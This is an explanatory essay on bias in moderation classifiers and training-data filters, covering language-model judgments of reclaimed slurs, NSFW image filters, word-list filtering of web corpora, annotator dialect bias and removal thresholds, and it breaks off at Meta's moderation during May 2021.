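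*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five widely used commercial moderation services, found that they still relied heavily on the names of groups to detect hate speech. They tended to flag reclaimed terms, replies to abuse and plain descriptions containing words such as "Jews" or "Gays". They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against disabled and LGBTQIA+ people.

Google is now retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models instead. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested Perspective and eight of these models, four built for moderation and four for general use. They used 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the group the slur targets. They measured each system's agreement with the annotators' majority using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree as often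 as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across all the posts, scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. On posts containing the n-word, almost every system scored below zero.

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard, a model that checks conversations with chatbots for harmful content, flagged every reclaimed use.

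The test is partly unfair to WildGuard, which its developers designed to judge requests to a chatbot rather than free-standing posts. The annotators were also told to suppose the author belonged to the group, information a moderation system usually lacks. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are no longer the strongest. Still, the test shows that replacing a classifier with a language model doesn't by itself solve the problem.

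Adding an instruction to the prompt takes much less work than collecting new examples, but it doesn't have the same effect. Chance and Chang added an instruction to the prompt for Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed language didn't break the rules. The model's average score fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed posts, but also by 6 points for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer harmless posts but was at greater risk of missing abuse. Adding definitions made the results worse for Llama 3 and WildChat.

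### Explicit-image filters and women

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) measured such errors in three publicly available filters for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. All three had been used to clean datasets or to check the output of image generators.

- NSFW-CNN is a neural network that its developers trained on images from a program that collects explicit material from the web.
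- CLIP-classifier takes CLIP's numerical description of an image and passes it to a small network, which learned from about 242,000 images in the LAION-5B dataset.
- CLIP-distance has no training examples of its own. It compares CLIP's description of an image with 17 undisclosed concepts and flags the image if it is close enough to any of them. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 used it as a safety check.

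The researchers ran the filters on two collections of ordinary photographs. They treated every photograph as safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive. Annotators had recorded the apparent sex and skin tone of the people shown. The table gives the results for the first collection, Google Conceptual Captions, which also had labels for age.

| False positive rate | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
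|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aged 0–14 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Aged 15–29 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Aged 30–64 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% |

CLIP-classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so it wasn't flagging pictures indiscriminately. In the second collection, Microsoft's COCO, CLIP-classifier's gap was only 4.3 points, and CLIP-distance flagged women and men at almost the same rate.

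Most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities, such as sport, eating or posing for a camera. To find out what had triggered the flags, the researchers covered parts of each image and recorded how the score changed. The face, especially a woman's, usually affected CLIP-classifier's score most. In one picture, a woman's face had the most effect even though a man beside her was wearing much less. CLIP-distance also flagged sausages and doughnuts. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes, so bare skin probably played a part too.

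All three filters flagged lighter-skinned people more often, the reverse of what Raji had seen at Clarifai. The same mechanism can produce both results, because the direction depends on a group's share of the explicit examples compared with its share of the safe ones. If dark-skinned people made up 5% of the explicit images and 10% of the safe ones, the ratio in the earlier calculation would be 0.5 instead of 6, and their photographs would get lower scores. A scraper that collects mostly white pornography could produce such a dataset. An auditor therefore can't predict which group a filter will disadvantage without knowing what is in both halves of its training data.

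Nobody has shown that this explains the results for skin tone. NSFW-CNN's developers didn't say how many images they used, and LAION's didn't say how they chose theirs. CLIP-distance must have got its bias from its 17 concepts or from CLIP itself. Leu and colleagues reported sex and skin tone separately, so part of the difference could be due to sex if more of the lighter-skinned people were women. There were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people, and NSFW-CNN's rate for darker skin is based on a single flagged photograph.

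The result for sex is easier to explain. Sexual images on the web show women especially often, while ordinary photographs show more men. The COCO sample had 8,017 pictures of men and 3,611 of women. A classifier trained on explicit and safe images from such sources can learn to treat a woman's face as a sign of explicit content. The Guardian's test of commercial "raciness" scores raised the possibility that annotators' ideas of what is suggestive could have the same effect.

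The audit didn't measure how often explicit images went undetected. Leu and colleagues said that reliable collections of labelled explicit images were lacking and that downloading such material raised ethical problems. This is a large gap in the evidence, because a filter that rarely flags men may be better at recognising harmless pictures of them, or it may also let through more explicit ones. The two cases would need different fixes, since lowering the scores of all images of women might only make the filter miss more explicit images of them.

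These errors can also distort research on AI. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined images on CivitAI, a site for sharing AI-generated pictures, and found that 85% of those showing women were rated above the mildest level, compared with 74% of those showing men. The site assigns these ratings partly with automatic classifiers, which the study acknowledges could account for some of the difference. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used an explicit-image detector to compare generated pictures of women and men, and warned that such detectors may be biased.

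### When filters clean training data

Developers also use filters to remove unwanted material from other models' training data. A mistaken flag then removes an example that a later model could have learned from, rather than hiding one post on a social network. If the filter makes more of these mistakes about one group, that group's share of the data shrinks.

One of the simplest filters is a list of forbidden words. Google researchers used one to make the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of English web pages for training the language model T5. They discarded any page containing a listed word. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recreated the dataset with and without this step and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

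Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were more likely to appear on removed pages than words for races or ethnic groups. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

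Dodge and colleagues also used a program trained on 60 million tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In the finished dataset, 97.8% of pages were in white-aligned English and 0.07% were in African American English. The program may be less reliable on web pages than on tweets, but the differences are large. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using such lists. They expected models trained on the data to do worse with text by and about these groups, though they didn't train any to check.

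Later work suggests that the effect depends heavily on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Profanity-check, a trained classifier, removed 0.89% and 0.21%, respectively. Perspective, with a threshold of 80%, removed about 0.1% of the mentions of every group.

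Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make women's underrepresentation worse, but the change they report is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and would account for 21.2% after filtering with the C4 list. Filters meant to select well-written pages had much larger effects in the opposite direction. One of them removed about 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. The harm filters also removed some text they were meant to remove, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The study covers only people whose names appear in databases such as Wikidata, so it doesn't measure what happens to text about everyone else.

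OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) shows the effect more directly by comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator. It set the classifiers' thresholds to miss as few of these images as possible, because teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget what it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

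Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less. OpenAI then compared two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE. When asked for "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the version trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data may have shown women in more sexual contexts, and the classifiers may have been biased.

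To correct this, OpenAI reweighted its data, as Amsterdam did with its welfare files, and gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had removed most often. Unlike Amsterdam, it didn't have to choose the groups in advance. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used the result to calculate a weight:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

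If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier to identify broad categories that had become scarce, since a more powerful one might have learned exactly which images the filters remove. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1% of their original levels, and GLIDE's pictures were much closer to those of the unfiltered version.

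Reweighting is an easy way to correct bias that a filter adds, but it only restores the original proportions. The unfiltered model already drew more men as chief executives, and reweighting doesn't change that. It also requires some images of each kind to remain after filtering, just as the correction for police patrols requires some patrols in every district.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for its next image generator, the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for especially harmful types. OpenAI says this left more data for training and reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures for the improvement. Even with these changes, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young before further adjustments.

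The same document shows how one classifier's mistakes can be passed on to another. To train a classifier to check DALL·E 3's pictures for sexual content, OpenAI first labelled each picture according to whether a text moderation tool had flagged its prompt. But flagged prompts often produced harmless pictures, so many labels were wrong. If the text tool had scored the word "gay" too highly, for example, harmless pictures of gay couples would have been labelled unsafe. OpenAI corrected many of the labels with a commercial image classifier from Microsoft, after checking 1,024 pictures by hand to choose its threshold. On one test, the false positive rate fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. The corrected labels depended partly on Microsoft's classifier and any biases it had.

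A filter that wasn't designed to detect harm can still exclude groups. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied the kind of caption-matching CLIP filter that Wang and colleagues later tried. They applied it to 12.8 million captioned images from the web and kept the best-matching 30%, the same share the makers of the DataComp dataset kept. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" were less likely to pass than captions with other identity words.

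In a random sample, Amazon's face software found about 11,000 images with a single face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women, and afterwards 63.9% more. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed more of a group that was already smaller. A second estimate of sex, based on CLIP itself, showed a smaller change in the same direction, from about 26% more men to 39% more.

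The pattern didn't hold for every group. Among children and teenagers, pictures of girls were more common than pictures of boys and passed more often. Images the CLIP-based method classed as Black passed more often than those it classed as white, although white faces made up two thirds of the total. The researchers had to infer everyone's sex, age and race with software that makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Some websites may also have better captions than others, so a lower pass rate doesn't prove that CLIP is biased against the people in the pictures.

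The makers of LAION-5B also used CLIP to choose their images, and the CLIP-classifier that flagged 18.5% of harmless pictures of women was trained on part of that dataset. The classifier's training therefore relied on CLIP twice, first to select the images and then to produce the descriptions of them that the classifier used. Hong and colleagues also found many images from pornographic websites that had passed both a filter for explicit content and the CLIP filter.

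## Labels that carry the annotators' culture, from 2019

A company that pays annotators to label offensive posts usually assumes that each post has one correct label, which any careful annotator can give. Several people label each post, and the company uses the majority's label. Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, point out that the websites where companies hire annotators treat these workers as interchangeable, although their experience and social position affect how they judge a text. If most annotators misread a dialect, their labels will be wrong in the same direction. A classifier trained on those labels can learn to flag harmless posts even if its examples are plentiful and evenly chosen.

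### Men's and women's labels

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, tested whether it matters who the annotators are. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten people. About 56% of the annotators were men and 29% were women. Women rated the comments slightly less toxic on average. They also agreed with one another slightly less. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, women scored 0.468 and men 0.494.

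The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's labels, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested them on new comments. The classifiers trained on men's labels caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women considered toxic. Those trained on women's labels caught 47% and 43%. Measured accuracy therefore depended on who had labelled the test comments, and hardly at all on who had labelled the training comments.

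Binns and colleagues describe the gap as extra false positives, but these figures show extra false negatives. The gap is also small. They divided annotators by sex because this gave them large, equal samples, and they warned that sex would rarely be the most important division.

### African American English and the "offensive" label

Two years later, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a much larger effect for African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people speak. Their paper, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compared how Jigsaw's Perspective scored equivalent sentences for toxicity. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect, scored 95%.

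Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets to see whether the labels might be responsible. Röttger and colleagues later used the same collections to train their BERT classifiers. Paid annotators had sorted the 24,783 tweets in the first collection into hate speech, offensive or neither. The 99,996 tweets in the second were labeled hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that looks for words typical of different communities.

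In the first collection, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive", on a scale from −1 to 1. In the second, it correlated at 0.35 with "abusive". Correlations with the most serious labels were far weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in the first collection and 0.14 for "hateful" in the second. The annotators seem to have found the dialect rude more often than hateful.

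Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and measured its mistakes on tweets held back from training.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: wrongly classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second collection: wrongly classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

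The first classifier was more accurate on African American English even though it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. This was possible because there were few such tweets. Its mistakes came to 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect, so at most about 12% of the dialect's tweets (5.7/46.3) can have had a label other than "offensive". The true false positive rate may be even higher if annotators labelled harmless tweets as offensive.

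The researchers also tested the classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for those in white-aligned English. In another collection, from 4,132 people who had stated their race, the averages were 20% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons assume the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

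### What happened when annotators knew the dialect

The correlations don't prove that annotators misread any tweets. The first collection came from a search for terms in a database of hate speech. The tweets in African American English that this search picked up could have been mostly vulgar or hostile, in which case the problem would be uneven examples, as with the word "gay" in Jigsaw's data.

Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 of the tweets and three groups of annotators. The first group saw only the text. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The researchers encouraged the third group to consider the author's likely race directly. Five people in each group judged each tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

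| | Text only | Told the likely dialect | Told to consider the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first column were statistically significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. Uneven sampling can't explain these differences because all three groups judged the same tweets. This is the best evidence that annotators' unfamiliarity with a dialect, or their failure to think about it, affects the labels.

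The experiment doesn't show which labels were right. Some annotators may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75% of them were white. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so we don't know how much of the gap in false positives doing so would remove.

### Five collections, three kinds of annotator

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested the first of those collections, which Davidson had helped create, and four others. They trained a simple classifier on each and ran the classifiers on tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black Americans ("Black-aligned") or white Americans ("white-aligned").

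| Tweets in the collection | Who labelled them | Flag | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,849 | Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 6,909 | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 24,783 | Paid annotators | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 20,360 | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 91,951 | Paid annotators | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

Davidson's own collection produced the largest gap. The one exception to the pattern was the classifier trained on the first collection, which flagged white-aligned tweets as racist more often. But it flagged almost no tweets from either group as racist, probably because most of the racist examples in that collection were about Muslims.

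Vocabulary explains much of the difference. The form of the n-word that many Black people use among themselves was fifteen times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing it, the ratio for "offensive" fell from 2.7 to 1.2 and the ratio for "abusive" from 2.2 to 1.3. The remaining gap could come from other words or from harmless features of the dialect. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the study could compare how often the classifiers flagged each group's tweets but could not measure how often they were wrong.

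Davidson and colleagues blamed both the search terms and the annotators, but couldn't say how much each contributed. About 48% of the people who labelled the largest collection lived in Venezuela, and its makers hadn't considered whether these annotators understood English well enough. Activists' labels led to a gap at least as wide as researchers' labels did. This is weak evidence against expert annotators, because the activists labelled tweets from the same keyword search and would have inherited any imbalance in it.

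### Annotators' beliefs

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found little support for the idea that annotators misjudge African American English because they don't know it, and that hiring more Black annotators would therefore help. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their politics and beliefs. White and Black annotators didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Only about 13% of the annotators were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

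Annotators' beliefs mattered more, especially for posts hostile to Black people. One questionnaire measured resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. People who scored high on it were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They were slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist, with a correlation of 0.09. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative annotators found posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did.

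A classifier trained on such annotators' labels could both miss abuse against Black users and flag Black users' own posts. Sap and colleagues looked for this in Perspective. Its scores for anti-Black posts had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with the ratings of people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers called the analysis a pilot.

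### What a majority vote discards

Companies usually reduce several annotators' answers to one label by majority vote. Suppose one annotator in ten reads a phrase as harmless, perhaps because only that tenth grew up hearing it, and five annotators chosen at random label each post. The harmless reading wins only if at least three of the five share it:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

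Annotators label the phrase "harmless" in fewer than nine out of 1,000 posts. A classifier trained on these labels would learn that almost everybody finds the phrase harmful.

| Share of annotators who read the phrase as harmless | Wins with 3 annotators | Wins with 5 | Wins with 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Adding annotators is the usual protection against careless labelling, but here it makes the minority reading even less likely to be chosen. Quality checks can have the same effect. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that companies get high agreement scores by removing annotators who disagree, and then mistake the uniform labels for good data.

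Annotators often disagree in real data. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three considered the post harmful but disagreed about whether it was hate speech or merely offensive.

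The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 73% of the pairs who disagreed about such a post, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. The two annotators seem to have noticed the same thing but judged it differently, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. However, HateXplain has no data on the annotators' backgrounds, so the study can't show that culture explains the different judgments.

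A classifier trained on the majority labels correctly labeled 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Part of that drop comes from how the researchers measured accuracy. When three people split two to one, an annotator picked at random from the three agrees with the majority only two thirds of the time. More worryingly, the classifier's average confidence was 71% when it was wrong about posts on the line between hateful and offensive. The majority labels did not record that people disagreed about these posts.

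### Who gets protection

Majority voting can also leave up posts that a minority finds harmful. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed the judgements of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. After accounting for differences such as age, education and politics, they estimated that women would remove 33% of comments and men 30%. Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents all wanted more removals than white respondents did.

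Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these people. In the basic version, one team member decided whether to remove each comment. They measured how much the average toxicity of the remaining comments fell, as judged by women and by men. It fell by 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men when the team matched the American population, and by 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men when the team resembled Reddit's mostly male moderators.

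A team that mirrored the population still didn't protect everyone equally. In all four realistic teams, Black respondents saw the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were protected as well as everyone else only when they made up about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population. When a majority of five decided each comment, that share had to be about 70%.

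These figures are not estimates for any real platform. The respondents were not professional moderators, and each comment had only about five ratings, so the researchers had to predict most of the votes in the majority-of-five version. Their measure does not count the loss to people whose harmless posts disappear.

Members of a group may not agree with each other either. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators about 300 posts containing slurs against their own communities. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.06 for posts with the n-word to 0.21 for posts with the b-word, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When so few annotators agree so little, their majority label is an unreliable standard, including for tests of language models, such as Chance and Chang's.

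The annotators' answers also depended on who they thought was speaking. Each annotator decided whether a filter should report a post, first assuming that its author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not. For posts with the n-word, the share of annotators who would report a post differed from Perspective's score by an average of 0.42 when they imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined someone else. Perspective's scores were therefore much closer to the annotators' answers for an author outside the group.

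The annotators came from networks of AI researchers and may not be typical of their communities. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison after that.

### The Guardian's test of "raciness"

Annotators' ideas about what is suggestive may affect image filters too. The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) describes how two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell to other companies. Some of these tools score an image's "raciness", or how sexually suggestive it is.

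Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, tested Microsoft's tool on photographs of himself. It gave him a raciness score below 22% when he posed bare-chested in long trousers, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when he held the bra beside him. It also gave a picture of two women in underwear 96% and one of two men in underwear 14%. It classified a photograph from the US National Cancer Institute demonstrating a breast examination as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence.

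The bra test is persuasive because the same man posed each time, so the bra most likely caused the jump. But a few pictures aren't enough to tell how often the tool makes mistakes about women in general. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said her team's first results did not suggest that false positives were disproportionately common for women. The Guardian quotes no figures from that check, so readers can't weigh it against the journalists' examples.

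The journalists didn't find out who had labelled the training images. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought it was probably straight men, who might associate a man exercising with fitness and a woman exercising with sex. The annotators might also have come from a more conservative culture. Both explanations are conjecture. The tool could have learned the same thing from correct labels if bras appeared more often in its sexual examples than in its harmless ones. The audit of explicit-image classifiers by Leu and colleagues also leaves open whether the labels or the mix of examples was responsible. GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm*, a guide for reporters, recommends asking vendors who did the labelling and whether anyone has audited the training data.

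### More varied annotators, or better-informed ones

Hiring a more varied group of annotators is the most common recommendation. Chen and Lee's simulations suggest that this would narrow some gaps, but that matching the population is not enough, particularly if the company keeps the majority vote. Recruiting people from the communities that suffer most abuse also places a burden on them, since they would spend their working days reading slurs and threats against people like themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues, who support such recruitment, say it requires fair pay, clear warnings and mental-health support.

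Gautam and Srinath also recommend clear guidelines, training and discussions in which annotators align their interpretations. These should reduce mistakes caused by ambiguous instructions, but they could also teach annotators in the minority to answer like the majority, a risk *The Consensus Trap* warns about.

Telling annotators the likely dialect has better experimental support and takes little extra work, but the context can be missing or wrong. Sap and colleagues had to infer dialect from the text, and a platform often doesn't know an author's race or their relationship with the person they are addressing. If it did know, it would have to decide whether to remove a word from one person's post and leave it in another's. Davidson and colleagues ask what should happen when a white user directs the n-word at a Black user, and say that researchers haven't agreed on how to build filters that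 respond to such differences.

### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can also train a classifier on every annotator's answer instead of only the majority answer. With soft labels, a post that two of three annotators call sexist gets the label "67% sexist". Developers can instead train the classifier to predict each annotator's answer separately.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tried both methods on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers who were born in the country concerned and still lived there labelled the comments in each dialect. Soft labels brought the classifiers' scores closer to the annotators' views on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Neither method reliably predicted which comments people would dispute.

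Muhumuza and colleagues found no such gain with HateXplain. Accuracy on disputed posts stayed at 58% with soft labels and fell to 55% when the classifier predicted each annotator's label separately and averaged the predictions. But Bazaid and Zubiaga measured how well the classifier matched the split among annotators, while Muhumuza and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the majority. Both methods did make the HateXplain classifiers less confident when they confused hateful and offensive posts, with confidence averaging 65% for soft labels and 50% for separate predictions.

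Other researchers model groups instead of individuals. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) describes a classifier that learns how different groups of annotators judge posts about different groups of people, and reports better predictions and smaller gaps on two toxicity datasets. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes finding the rules that underrepresented groups seem to follow and adding them to the rules learned from the majority. An added rule can only make a verdict more severe, so it could help catch abuse that most annotators overlook, but it couldn't stop the system from flagging a harmless phrase that most of them find offensive.

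### Choosing one rule

Even a platform that records disagreement carefully has to either keep or remove each post. In the earlier example, where one annotator in ten considers a phrase harmless, the soft label would be 90% harmful. A filter with a threshold of 50%, or even 80%, would remove the phrase, as the majority vote would.

To change the result, the platform has to give some people's answers more weight. "Jury learning", which Chen and Lee recommend, lets developers specify which groups a classifier should represent and in what proportions. Suppose the tenth who find the phrase harmless are the dialect's speakers. If they get seven of the twelve seats on a simulated jury, the other five jurors, or 42%, vote that the phrase is harmful, and the post stays up at a threshold of 50%. But somebody has to decide how many seats the speakers should get and which phrases need such a jury.

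Binns and colleagues had already argued that no classifier can be neutral about contested speech and that no formula can settle how far it should reflect each viewpoint. They proposed letting a community's purpose guide the choice. A community that loses members because it removes too many posts should try to lower its false positive rate, while one that loses them because of abuse should try to lower its miss rate. This works better for a forum whose members share some norms than for a large social network, where the same post reaches people who disagree about it.

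Muhumuza and colleagues suggest leaving the disputed posts to human reviewers. A platform could do this if its classifier reliably identified those posts, but the Arabic classifiers didn't. The reviewers would also bring their own norms, so the platform would still have to decide whom to hire.

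## Cautious removal settings and who bears their cost, from 2021

A company that fears missing a threat may lower the threshold at which its filter removes posts. If the filter gives one group's harmless posts higher scores, because of uneven examples or annotators who misread a dialect, that group will lose the most posts when the threshold drops. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered its thresholds in the Middle East in 2023 and announced higher ones in 2025, so its record shows the effects of both lowering and raising them.

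### The costs behind a threshold

Suppose a calibrated score gives a post a probability p of being harmful. If the company removes the post, there is a chance of 1−p that it was harmless. Call the damage from removing a harmless post cFP, for false positive. The expected cost of removal is then (1−p) × cFP. If the company leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × cFN, where cFN is the damage from a harmful post that the filter misses. Removal is the cheaper choice when (1−p) × cFP is no greater than p × cFN, which rearranges to

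p ≥ cFP/(cFP + cFN)

The right-hand side is the threshold, so anyone who knows a company's threshold can work out how it weighs the two mistakes, even if nobody at the company discussed it in those terms.

| Threshold | Implied weighing of costs | Harmless posts among those scoring exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | A wrongful removal is 4 times as bad as a miss | 1 in 5 |
| 50% | Both are equally bad | 1 in 2 |
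| 40% | A miss is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful removal | 3 in 5 |
| 25% | A miss is 3 times as bad as a wrongful removal | 3 in 4 |

Many of the posts a filter removes score well above the threshold, so the overall share of mistakes is lower than the last column.

The rule supports different thresholds for different actions. Hiding a comment does its author less damage than deleting a post and penalising the account, so a company can reasonably hide comments at a lower score. It can also set a lower threshold for a possible call to murder than for a possible insult. But a rise in the number of harmful posts doesn't justify a lower threshold if each one does the same damage as before, because calibrated scores would rise as harmful posts became more common, and the filter would remove more posts at the old threshold.

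The rule adds up the harm from errors regardless of who suffers it. A wrongful removal harms the author and people who would have wanted to read the post, while a miss harms the people the post threatens or insults. A threshold can minimise the total harm and still leave one group with most of it.

### A lower threshold in two groups

In a made-up example, a company's filter scores posts on an arbitrary scale and removes those above a threshold. Harmful posts average 3 in both groups of users, while harmless posts average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, perhaps because the filter misreads some of B's slang. For each group, the scores of harmful and harmless posts follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. During a crisis, the company lowers the threshold from 2.5 to 1.5.

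| | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, both groups | 31% | 7% |
| Wrongful removals per 10,000 harmless posts, A | 62 | 668 |
| Wrongful removals per 10,000 harmless posts, B | 228 | 1,587 |
| Difference between B and A | 166 | 919 |
| Ratio of B to A | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The chance that the filter removes a harmless post from B has risen from about 2% to 16%, and the difference between the groups is more than five times as large as before, even though the filter is now fairer by the ratio. The difference would keep growing until the threshold reached 0.25, when the filter would remove 40% of A's harmless posts and 60% of B's.

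If each group writes 100 harmful posts for every 10,000 harmless ones, the lower threshold catches 24 more of those 100 in each group. For each extra harmful post caught, it wrongly removes about 25 more harmless posts in group A and about 56 more in group B.

This gap arises because the same score is weaker evidence of harm in B than in A. Unequal base rates, which could have caused the gap in the COMPAS dispute, don't explain it. A score of 2.5 is about 20 times as common among A's harmful posts as among its harmless ones, but only 6.5 times as common in B. The scores therefore don't meet the cost rule's requirement that a score mean the same thing for everyone.

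The company could raise the threshold for B to 2. That would cut B's wrongful removals to 668, the same as A's, but the miss rate for B's harmful posts would rise from 7% to 16%. Retraining the filter until B's harmless posts also averaged 0 would achieve the same reduction without any extra misses, but it takes data and time that a company in a crisis may not have.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

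In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governs Gaza. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech and that antisemitic posts were increasing. That September, the Oversight Board, which Meta had set up to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published the results a year later (BSR, 2022).

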